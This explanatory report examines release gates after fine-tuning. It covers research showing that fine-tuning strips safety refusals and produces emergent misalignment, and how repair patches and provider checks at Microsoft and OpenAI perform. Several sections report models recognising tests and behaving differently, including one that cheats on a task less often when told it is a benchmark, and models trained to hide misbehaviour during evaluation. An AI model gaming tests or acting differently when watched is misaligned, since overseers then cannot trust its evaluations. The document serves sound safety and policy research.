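# Mandatory safety checks between fine-tuning an AI model and releasing it

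## What fine-tuning changes and what a release gate consists of

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model, usually on a much smaller set of data. Companies use it to turn a general model into a legal assistant or a reader of X-rays, and the developers of the largest models use it to prepare their own models for the public. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that fine-tuning also tends to weaken the safety behaviour that the original developer trained in, even when the new data are harmless. A release gate is a step that a model must pass before anyone may deploy or publish it. The policy question is whether laws, companies or platforms should put such a gate after fine-tuning, so that whoever changes a model has to test it again, or train some of its safety back in, before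 release.

### From training run to product

A language model is a very large network of simple processing units. Training sets the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, which determine how the model behaves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides making an AI product into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data. They then pre-train the model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives it a broad knowledge of language and facts. The third stage is fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples from a particular field or of a particular kind of answer; in reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. They usually alternate this training with tests until the model meets their specification. They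 then build the model into a system with filters, web access and a user interface, deploy the system, and keep updating it, often with more fine-tuning.

So fine-tuning happens on both sides of the release date, and a single test at the end of development cannot cover all of it.

Engineers often use "base model" to mean a model that has only been pre-trained. A broader definition is more useful for rules about modified models. Here, the base model is whatever model a fine-tuner starts from, including a finished chatbot that has already had safety training. The fine-tuned model is a derivative model, and so is a model made by merging the weights of two others.

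*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared publicly released copies of models from before and after each stage of training, counting a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning did change were spread across nearly every layer of the network. One of the models was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by putting a pre-trained model through more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. It kept 86% of its starting weights, yet its behaviour changed substantially. A rule that measured a modification by counting altered weights would therefore miss some large changes in behaviour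 and flag nearly every trivial supervised run, so someone has to run the model and examine its behaviour to find out what has changed.

### A test result belongs to one version

A safety evaluation tests whether a model gives harmful output or has dangerous abilities or tendencies. The evaluator sends requests to one particular set of weights, with particular settings and filters around it, and the score describes that combination. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a paper on the logic of AI evaluation, argues that claims about a model's outputs need new evidence once the model has changed materially, but that task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about the unchanged parts can often be reused. This reuse makes retesting considerably cheaper than testing from scratch.

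There are cheap ways to take a first look. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, proposes sending the same requests to the old version and the new one and estimating how often the type of outcome differs:

D = Pr[ g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x) ]

Here x is a request and g is how a model version handles it, whether by answering, declining, passing it to a human, or authorising an action. A high D is not necessarily a failure, since the update may have improved the model's behaviour, but it identifies the requests worth reading. D misses cases where both versions answer but the new answer is worse.

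Outsiders often cannot tell which version of a model a published result describes. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published safety figures, but only Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, named the exact version it had tested, and it did so only in part. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one described in the safety document. DeepSeek kept the product name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. The study covers only what companies disclose, so some may well keep exact records in-house that regulators and customers cannot check.

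### Three situations

Who does the fine-tuning largely settles who is able to test the result and who could stop its release.

A laboratory that updates its own model is in the easiest position because it holds the weights, the earlier versions and the test sets. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, models since succeeded by version 5.2, Anthropic describes testing several snapshots during training and then determining the risk level from the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Even so, the tested model is not always the released one. The experts who tested how much Mythos 5.1 could help with chemical and biological weapons generally used an earlier snapshot without safety training, because refusals lower scores on such tests. Anthropic considers that snapshot representative.

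A customer can also fine-tune a model through a provider's service, uploading data while the provider runs the training and hosts the result. As Stanford HAI points out, the customer changes the model without direct access to its weights. The customer knows what the model is for, but the provider holds the model and can decline to serve it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which permits such modifications, grew from about 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Not all of them fine-tune models, but at that scale checks have to be mostly automated.

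An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and change. The upstream developer (the organisation that trained the base model) cannot recall the weights and may never learn what a downstream developer (a person or organisation that modifies someone else's model) has done with them. Williams and colleagues cite a count of more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing them, many apparently modified copies of others. No provider controls whether a fine-tuned version is released. The hosting site is the closest thing to a checkpoint, but nobody has to use one. However, a fine-tuner who holds the weights can inspect the model more closely than a customer using a provider's service, and may be better placed to repair it.

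### The seven parts of a gate

Proposals for compulsory checks often name a test and leave the rest vague. A working gate has seven parts. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's account of how it meets Californian and European rules for the most advanced models, shows what most of those parts look like inside a company.

| Part | What it settles | In OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which change or threshold makes the gate apply | Deployment of a model that falls under those rules |
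| Responsible party | Who must carry out the check | OpenAI |
| Test | What that party must run | Automated evaluations, with further evidence such as attempts by experts to draw out harmful behaviour |
| Pass mark | Which result is good enough | Remaining risk within acceptable levels, judged with the help of risk tiers and a safety margin |
| Decision-maker | Who rules on the result | OpenAI, with recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group and outside experts |
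| Record | What others can inspect afterwards | A written justification, including the conditions under which it might stop holding |
| Penalty | What skipping the gate costs | A matter for the law rather than the company |

If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI deploys the model only after extra safeguards reduce it. The same company tests the model, judges the results and releases it, which is normal for an internal procedure but an obvious point for outside critics to raise.

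It is hard to define which changes should trigger a new check. Abraham and Bucknall suggest three triggers. A marked shift in a model's abilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, a measurable drift in its general behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a surrounding component, such as a filter, would require a logged disclosure. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations. The first trigger is somewhat circular, since someone must run a test to learn whether a test is due. Running a short, fixed set of requests after every change is probably the only way to avoid this.

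Safety tests can also miss languages or configurations that users will encounter. After fine-tuning on harmless data, *Lost in Refusal* (2026) recommends repeating the safety evaluation in every language the model will serve, including languages absent from the training data. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends testing the configuration that users will get, with its memory, tools and workflows, because these can change behaviour even when the weights stay the same.

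Some gates only test the model, while others also require safety repair, which is training or editing after fine-tuning that is meant to restore lost safety behaviour. *SafeGene* (2026) describes one such repair, a reusable add-on for fine-tuned models. Across five model families, the add-on cut the average share of successful attacks from about 40% to about 28%, while accuracy on the models' ordinary tasks stayed at 90%. A rule that requires repair also needs to require a test afterward, because a developer could otherwise apply the repair, comply with the rule, and release a model on which more than a quarter of attacks still succeed.

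A gate that can stop a release also differs from a duty to publish, which a company can meet by disclosing a bad result. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an analysis by the evaluation organisation METR, finds that companies' own policies include conditions for halting deployment. By contrast, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the statutes of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Federal law may go further, since negotiators in the US Senate want a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

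### The dispute over compulsory checks

Supporters argue that a base model can pass its evaluation and become unsafe when someone trains it further (Centre for Future Generations, *Why we should regulate AI before development*). The earlier certificate then covers a model that nobody is using. Williams and colleagues note that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training, so a downstream developer can cheaply undo safeguards that an upstream developer built to comply with the law. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, think that most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware that they are deploying a less safe model, and developers do not volunteer for a test if they see no reason to run it.

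Critics answer that the checks would burden the wrong people. Williams and colleagues, who are sympathetic to regulation, concede that compliance costs weigh most on small firms, which may leave the market or ignore the rule, and that a regulator would struggle to police so many developers. They also found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, although it is hard to prove that a modification caused a given harm. The suspicion that checks favour large firms has some recent support. Stan (2026) complains in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies have read the White House's unpublished rules for reviewing advanced models, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

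Supporters find the objection about paperwork the hardest to dismiss because some of them raise it themselves. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* proposes a detailed declaration for evaluators but acknowledges that someone could complete every field using evidence too weak for the purpose. CFG calls testing before deployment necessary but insufficient, since some dangerous abilities may appear only in use and an advanced model might recognise a test and change its behaviour.

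Much of this disagreement is about quantities. Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance now, and duties on upstream developers to plan for modifications. If the evidence of harm warrants it, they would later place direct duties on downstream developers who knowingly weaken safeguards or have reason to think they have created an unacceptable risk. Whether this approach is too weak depends on how often fine-tuned models are unsafe, how well tests find the unsafe ones, and what happens after a failure.

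### A formula for the net benefit

A simple expression puts those quantities together for one release:

**Net benefit = p·d·s·H − C − (1 − p)·f·B**

- p is the share of models reaching the gate that are unsafe.
- d is the detection rate, the share of unsafe models that the test fails.
- s is the chance that a failure really stops or fixes the release.
- H is the harm avoided when that happens.
- C is the cost of testing.
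- f is the false alarm rate, the share of acceptable models that the test fails.
- B is the cost of blocking an acceptable model.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose p is 5%, d is 60%, s is 50% and H is $1,000,000. The gate then avoids 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $15,000 of expected harm per release. Testing costs $5,000. If f is 2% and B is $50,000, false alarms cost another 0.95 × 0.02 × $50,000 = $950 on average. The expected net benefit is $9,050 per release.

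If s is zero, some models fail the test but every developer releases anyway. The gate then prevents no harm and holds back no acceptable models, so there is no blocking cost and the net loss is the $5,000 cost of the gate, even if the test is perfect. With the other invented numbers unchanged, s has to reach about 20% before the gate pays for itself.

The result is just as sensitive to which models are tested. If only 2% of them are unsafe, the gate roughly breaks even. If the harm at stake is $100,000 instead of $1,000,000, it loses $4,450 per release. The trigger therefore matters a great deal, because the same test can be worth requiring for a model that gives medical advice but wasteful for one that sorts invoices. A repair requirement also changes the result, by raising both s and C.

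The formula treats p and d as fixed, but both can change when developers expect a test. Developers may train more carefully, which lowers p, or train their models to pass that particular test, which lowers d. H should include only harm that would have occurred without the gate. If a developer would have run the same test and acted on it anyway, the rule adds only administrative work. An average over all releases also obscures how much the expense matters to each developer. A $5,000 bill is negligible to a large laboratory but may be more than a hobbyist spent on the entire fine-tune.

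## Whether lost safety can be detected and repaired after fine-tuning

A mandatory safety check is worthwhile only if tests find most of the unsafe models and someone can then fix them. Much of the research on both points starts from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main commercial models, on ten harmful examples. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service and paid less than $0.20. Afterwards the model complied with harmful requests it had previously refused.

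Qi and colleagues found that ordinary data also weakened the model's refusals, although to a lesser extent. Screening customers' uploads for dangerous content might catch ten openly harmful examples, but it will not catch harmless data that has this effect. Other researchers soon extended both results. Fraser and colleagues cite experiments in which 340 harmful examples removed the safeguards of the larger GPT-4, and in which fine-tuned versions of Llama 2-Chat, Meta's open-weight chatbot, refused only about 1% of unsafe instructions where the originals had refused all of them. They also cite work on harmless data, in which examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematics did the most damage.

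### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found a different kind of damage. They fine-tuned a model to write code with security holes, and it then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. The insecure code alone therefore cannot explain the effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that others have since produced it with training data on medicine, finance and extreme sports.

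*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect appears across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, even when the fine-tuner trains only a very small add-on to the model. Researchers still dispute its cause, and the rival explanations are hard to test against each other because each rests on a different mix of models, data and training set-ups.

A release gate that tests only refusals can miss misbehaviour, because a model may still refuse to explain how to build a bomb while giving dangerous advice to someone who asked an innocent question. The misbehaviour also varies with the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, whereas models trained on incorrect advice directly recommend harmful things. Its benchmark therefore measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately,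 and compares each badly trained model with one trained on matching harmless data.

Even a broad test can miss misalignment if it asks the wrong questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that some questions draw out misalignment from narrow fine-tuning much more than others. They could partly predict which ones from the model's internal activity on those questions before the fine-tuning. An evaluator with access to the base model might use this to pick questions in advance, though nobody seems to have built a mandatory test that way.

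### How far a score moves by chance

Fraser and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council wanted to study ways to limit the damage fine-tuning does to safety, but they could not tell how much of the difference between two safety scores was real.

The researchers fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, on 14,624 examples from each of two public collections of ordinary questions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca. They trained every combination of model and data five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. Each run made five passes through the data, and they saved a copy of the model after each pass. Together with a side experiment, this produced 150 fine-tuned models. They then gave each model 440 unsafe requests, and an automatic judge measured the share that the model fulfilled.

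Every combination became substantially more harmful than its base model, but the size of the increase was much less consistent. In the most extreme case, Llama fine-tuned for four passes on Dolly fulfilled either 73% or 82% of the unsafe requests, depending on the seed. The two models differed by about 40 of the 440 requests, though a developer would describe them identically.

Repeated tests of the same model still gave varying results. At the usual settings, a language model picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. When asked for an insult aimed at Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model produced a rebuke on one attempt and racist remarks on another. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, increased average harmfulness for the Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones.

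In the side experiment, Fraser and colleagues had Llama answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions itself, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. Harmfulness stayed far lower than after training on the human-written answers. The loss of safety therefore seems to come from the new content rather than from fine-tuning itself. In a smaller trial on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, however, the fine-tuned versions scored safer than the original, probably because OpenAI adds protections of its own.

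### When the judge misreads the answer

In a later paper, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, the same group (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies picked their training settings arbitrarily, whereas a real developer keeps the version that does its job best. They fine-tuned four small models from the Llama and Qwen families on five harmless datasets, four of which have answers that a program can mark right or wrong. They tracked accuracy alongside safety, which they measured with 1,840 unsafe requests from four test collections.

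In their results, fine-tuning did not always leave models less safe. Safety generally fell during the first pass or two through the data and then recovered, and the final versions were usually also the most accurate. By the end, only the smallest model was more harmful on average than before fine-tuning. Both eight-billion-weight models were about as harmful as before, and Qwen-4B was less harmful. In the 2025 study, by contrast, harmfulness stayed high or kept rising with further training.

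Some of the worst scores were measurement errors. Two of the datasets train a model to answer with a single letter or a yes or no. After this training, the Qwen models often answered the safety questions with a single letter too. Llama Guard, the automatic judge, classified many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful help. The harmfulness score of one Qwen-8B version rose from 6.8% to 35.8% after training on multiple-choice science questions. A release check that relied on this judge could block a model because it had lost the ability to converse.

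The opposite error is also possible. A model that answers only in letters might choose the harmful option when a request is written as a multiple-choice question. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite work showing that this format can get around refusals. They suggest rewriting safety questions in the format the model will be used with, and recommend always measuring how coherent the answers are, so that people reading the score can tell incoherent answers from harmful ones.

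Changing the judge or the questions can reverse the verdict on a model's safety, even when the model's answers make sense. When the smallest Llama model was trained on Alpaca, harmful answers became rarer with more training according to one judge, but compliance with unsafe requests rose according to another. After training on school maths, Llama-8B was much less harmful than before on one set of questions and more harmful on another. The judges disagree partly because they measure different things. If a model answers a dangerous question harmlessly, for instance by explaining the risks, one judge counts the answer as compliance and the other counts it as safe.

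### What this does to a pass mark

Suppose a regulator requires that no more than 10% of a model's answers be harmful. According to figures from Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Qwen-4B as its developer released it would fail, with 27% of answers harmful, but the copy they fine-tuned on school maths would pass, with 8.5%. If the regulator instead required a fine-tuned model to be no more harmful than its base model, a copy of Qwen-4B fine-tuned on science questions would pass with 14.2%, and a copy of Llama-8B fine-tuned on maths would fail with 6.9%, because its base model scored 5.1%.

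Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model is fairer to downstream developers, who should not have to answer for faults they inherited. A fixed safety threshold matters more to users, because they are exposed to the whole risk, including any that came from the base model. A rule could use both tests, but it would have to specify who is responsible when the base model already fails the threshold.

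Sampling error also makes results unreliable for models near the pass mark. If a model's true rate of harmful answers is 10%, a test with 440 questions will usually give a result between 7% and 13%. A developer who fails narrowly therefore has good reason to run the test again. In the invented example from the previous section, the detection rate was 60%. If developers may take the test three times and keep the best result, and the attempts are independent, the detection rate falls to about 22% (0.6³). The expected net benefit then drops from $9,050 per release to almost nothing after paying for the extra tests. Repeated attempts on one model would not be fully independent, so the real losses would be smaller.

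A workable rule would therefore have to specify the judge, the settings and the number of runs in advance, count every run, and send borderline models to human readers. Fraser and colleagues recommend repeated measurements and testing at every setting users can choose. The test questions would probably have to stay secret, since developers could otherwise train for them.

### Repair as a compulsory stage

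Developers can begin repair during fine-tuning by mixing safety data into the training set, typically harmful requests paired with refusals, so that the model is trained to refuse while it learns the new task. Fraser and colleagues deliberately used versions of Dolly and Alpaca without safety-related questions, because such questions might have hidden the damage they wanted to measure. Adding safety data takes little extra work, but only whoever runs the fine-tuning can do it, so the method is unavailable to a company that downloads somebody else's finished model.

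That company could repeat the safety training that the upstream developer gave the original model. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, note that this is often impractical because of the computing cost, the delay, or the lack of any record of how the model was made. So researchers have put much of their effort into patches that alter a finished model with little or no training.

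SafeLoRA is one of the better-known methods for repairing safety lost in fine-tuning. It works on models fine-tuned with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. SafeLoRA subtracts the weights of a model without safety training from those of the same model with it, which roughly shows what the safety training changed. It then compares the add-on with this difference, layer by layer. In layers where the two point in very different directions, it replaces that part of the add-on with its projection onto the safety directions, which reduces the conflicting change.

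Vishnubhotla and colleagues ran SafeLoRA with various settings and picked out the safest result and the most accurate one. The table shows four of their sixteen combinations of model and task. Each cell gives task accuracy, then the share of harmful answers.

| Model and task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Safest SafeLoRA version | Most accurate SafeLoRA version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, maths | 68.5% / 6.9% | 49.7% / 2.5% | 67.8% / 3.2% |
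| Llama-1B, science | 55.4% / 10.8% | 46.3% / 6.0% | 47.4% / 8.3% |
| Qwen-4B, maths | 72.8% / 8.5% | 78.1% / 6.6% | 79.1% / 6.9% |
| Qwen-8B, science | 77.7% / 5.7% | 67.8% / 6.6% | 75.9% / 9.7% |

SafeLoRA's effects varied with its settings and the model. On Llama-8B, one configuration lowered accuracy by almost 19 points, while another achieved most of the same safety gain and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Qwen-4B became both safer and more accurate. Qwen-8B became less accurate and more harmful, so a law requiring developers to apply SafeLoRA would have damaged that model.

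Han and Takahashi, of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, designed a patch that needs no information about how the fine-tuner trained the model. They start from the original safety-trained model and record its internal activity on harmful and on harmless requests. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v, which they scale to length 1. They then add the following change to certain weight matrices of the fine-tuned model:

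ΔW = λ · v · (vᵀW)

W is the existing matrix, and vᵀW picks out the part of its output that lies along the safety direction v. Adding λ times that part strengthens it without changing the rest of the output, so a λ of 0.2 makes the signal along v 20% stronger. Extracting the directions for a small model took one or two minutes on a single chip, and the same patch can be applied to every fine-tuned copy of that base model.

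They tested it on publicly available fine-tuned models, some of them deliberately unsafe, and compared it with two earlier patches, SafetyLock and RESTA. SafetyLock adds safety directions to the model's internal activity while it runs. RESTA makes a deliberately unsafe copy of the original model, subtracts the copy's weights from the original's, and adds part of the difference to the fine-tuned model. The table gives average scores out of 100 for eight models derived from Llama-3.2-1B. Higher is better in every column.

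| Version | Resists harmful requests | Resists cyber misuse | Answers harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original safety-trained model | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned, no patch | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| With SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 |
| With RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| With Safety Direction Adapter | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 |

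All three patches raised resistance to harmful requests back above the original model's level. SafetyLock also made the model refuse many more harmless requests, which a test of safety alone would not detect. None of the patches restored the knowledge and reasoning lost in fine-tuning, although the original model scored so low on this measure that these scores are weak evidence.

The original level is also a modest target. At 59.3, about 41% of attacks on the patched models still succeeded on average. The comparison somewhat favours the new patch, because Han and Takahashi derived its directions from about 60% of the prompts in each test collection and scored it on the rest, while the other two methods used their own separate data.

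Averages also hide some failures. Three of the eight Llama models were worse overall with the patch than without it. On models derived from the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, the patch raised resistance to harmful requests by 5.6 points but lowered the score for answering harmless requests by 7.6, and the overall average fell slightly. Fine-tuning had not reduced the smaller Qwen models' average resistance to harmful requests. It mainly made them refuse more harmless ones, so a compulsory safety patch would have tried to restore resistance that, on average, they had not lost.

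The judging problem also arises here. Han and Takahashi used three language models as judges and took the majority verdict. All three agreed on only 22.4% of about 276,000 judgements, and relying on a single judge could turn an apparent gain in safety into a loss. They therefore treat the exact size of their gains as indicative.

Emergent misalignment may be harder to remove once training is over. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces it to a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that exist before any fine-tuning. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to an untouched model produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. Editing the weights afterwards left the misbehaviour in place. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* cites more hopeful work, in which directions found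 in one fine-tuned model helped suppress misalignment in another. For now, the evidence favours preventing misalignment during fine-tuning, which a pre-release check can only encourage.

### Models that recognise tests

Every method described so far assumes that a model behaves in a test roughly as it will in use. That assumption has become less reliable as models have improved. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models it examined, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to tell test prompts from real ones with accuracy well above chance. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its o3 and newer models reasoned more about being tested as their training progressed.

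Recognising a test does not always change how a model behaves in it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in compliance between when they appeared to be observed and when they did not. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes some experiments in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and others, on open-weight reasoning models, in which this had at most a small effect.

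Newer models may be different. In a tentative experiment that took a couple of days, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered a chance to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% with one added line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

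*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, which was the less expected result. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect, which reversed when the stated purpose was wrong. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, an article by a consultant, reports that one of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol, succeeded 92% of the time when told that the test concerned respect for warnings, and 18% when told that it concerned resistance to hidden malicious instructions.

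OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, describes three sources of evidence (fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that actively look for bad behaviour) and discusses where each falls short. According to SEIKOURI, OpenAI also says that each new generation of its models recognises or suspects tests more often. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to give an assessment for this reason.

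*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Repeating the test does not average out this error, and a regulator cannot simply add a safety margin, because the error might go either way.

Small fine-tuned models are probably less affected, since the ability to recognise tests grows with size. But fine-tuning can also create the problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently whenever it recognised a test. When they adjusted its internal activity during the test, it behaved as it did with real users. This technique requires access to the model's internals, which a regulator using an ordinary interface does not have.

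## Automatic checks on customers' fine-tuned models at Microsoft and OpenAI

A provider that fine-tunes and hosts its customers' models can withhold any that fail a safety test. Microsoft and OpenAI have both built automatic checks that do this, although OpenAI is now closing the service that includes its check.

### Microsoft's two checks

Microsoft introduced its checks in May 2024, when it opened GPT-4 fine-tuning to customers of its Azure cloud service. *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements* (AliciaFrame, 2024), a post on a Microsoft blog, gave two reasons for them: customers worried that fine-tuning would accidentally remove a model's safeguards, and Microsoft wanted to stop people from deliberately adapting a powerful model for harm. Unlike customers who remove safeguards by accident, people who do it deliberately have a reason to hide it and will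 try to get past the checks.

According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the first check comes before training, when software screens the uploaded data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories it found and asks for corrected data.

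The second check comes after training. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the finished model and measures how often the answers contain harmful content in the same four categories. If the rate is higher than Microsoft accepts, the customer cannot deploy the model. The customer again learns which categories were at fault and can revise the data or the intended use and resubmit the job. Microsoft does not charge for a training run whose model fails. GPT-4 training cost $102 an hour when the checks began.

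Microsoft gives more detail about its safety evaluations for AI applications generally. A GPT-4o model fine-tuned for the task sends the application hostile requests, and a second GPT-4o model labels the risk of each answer on a four-step scale from very low to high. The check on fine-tuned models also uses Azure's built-in risk measures, so it probably works in much the same way. If so, it also has the weaknesses of automatic judges, which can mislabel answers that are merely incoherent.

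Customers cannot change the thresholds, and the content filters they configure in Azure have no effect on the safety evaluation. A publisher fine-tuning a model to edit crime novels would therefore face the same limit on violence as a bank. Fixed thresholds stop customers from choosing an easier test, but they don't account for how much the risk depends on what a model is for. Microsoft publishes neither the acceptable rate nor the number of simulated conversations, so a customer whose model fails cannot tell by how much.

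Microsoft runs the evaluation in a private workspace in the same geographical area as the customer's other Azure resources. It stores no training data during the evaluation and keeps only the final assessment, "deployable" or "not deployable". Customers with confidential data have good reason to want this. But if a model that passed later causes harm, an investigator cannot tell from the stored verdict which questions Microsoft asked or how close the score came to the limit. The verdict is also not a signed record that an outsider could check. If Microsoft discovers a fault in its automatic judge, it cannot review old answers without running the test again.

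An undated version of Microsoft's description of the checks names only GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. By May 2026, the list of models available for fine-tuning in Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* also included the GPT-4.1 family, the reasoning model o4-mini, GPT-5 for selected customers, and four open-weight models, among them versions of Llama and Qwen. The checks evidently cover more than the three older models, because a customer who pauses the training of any OpenAI model on the service receives a deployable copy only after safety evaluations. It is less clear whether fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models must also pass the checks before deployment.

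Microsoft saves a copy of the model after each pass through the training data and lets the customer deploy any of the three most recent copies, in case the last has memorised its training examples. Fraser and colleagues found that safety scores can change considerably from one pass to the next, so a mandatory check on such a service has to test every copy that a customer could deploy.

### OpenAI's thirteen categories

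OpenAI's check has the same basic design but divides harmful content into finer categories. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each finished model in 13 categories and sets a separate pass threshold for each. Several categories subdivide the subjects on Microsoft's list. For example, OpenAI counts instructions for self-harm separately from expressions of an intention to self-harm. Other categories cover additional subjects, such as propaganda, sensitive data and "illicit", which includes advice on committing crimes, even minor ones such as shoplifting. If too many answers fail in any one category, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which thresholds it missed.

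Testing for more categories catches more kinds of harm, but it also gives an acceptable model more chances to fail. If each of 13 independent tests had a false alarm rate of 1%, an acceptable model would fail at least one of them about 12% of the time (1 − 0.99¹³). With four tests, it would do so about 4% of the time. Real categories overlap, which reduces the difference, and OpenAI may well have set its thresholds with this in mind. A regulator who requires many tests still has to allow for the added false alarms.

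OpenAI suggests that customers use the categories a model failed to decide what to change in their training data, and refers them to its published rules for model behaviour for ideas. In practice, the customer is doing a form of safety repair before trying again. This could produce a safer model, or one that has learned to refuse only the kind of question it failed on.

Neither company's list has a category for deception or seeking control, two of the behaviors researchers look for in emergent misalignment. OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations as well, because its categories may not cover what matters for a particular use.

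OpenAI also checks fine-tuned models after release. In *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), it promised to run automated safety tests on them continuously and to monitor how customers use them. By June 2026, OpenAI's *Safety checks* described newer software that sorts incoming requests by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI warns it, and if they continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access. The newer checks apply only to GPT-5 and later models, and the guide to supervised fine-tuning lists only GPT-4.1 models, so most fine-tuned models appear not to be covered.

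### When a harmless-looking job fails

In October 2025 a developer complained on OpenAI's forum, in a thread called *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, that a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini had failed the company's check. The training data paired questions about analysing data with step-by-step plans, which does not sound dangerous. The developer then retrained on an older dataset whose model had passed, using the same random seed and settings, and the new model failed too. The reply on the forum was that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, and that the developer might need to wait a day or two before retrying.

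The update suggests that the fault was in OpenAI's system but does not prove it, because training twice with the same seed can occasionally produce different models, as Microsoft warns users of its own service. A single complaint is also not enough to tell how common such failures are. It does show that a developer would need the version of the test and the scores from both occasions to contest a result.

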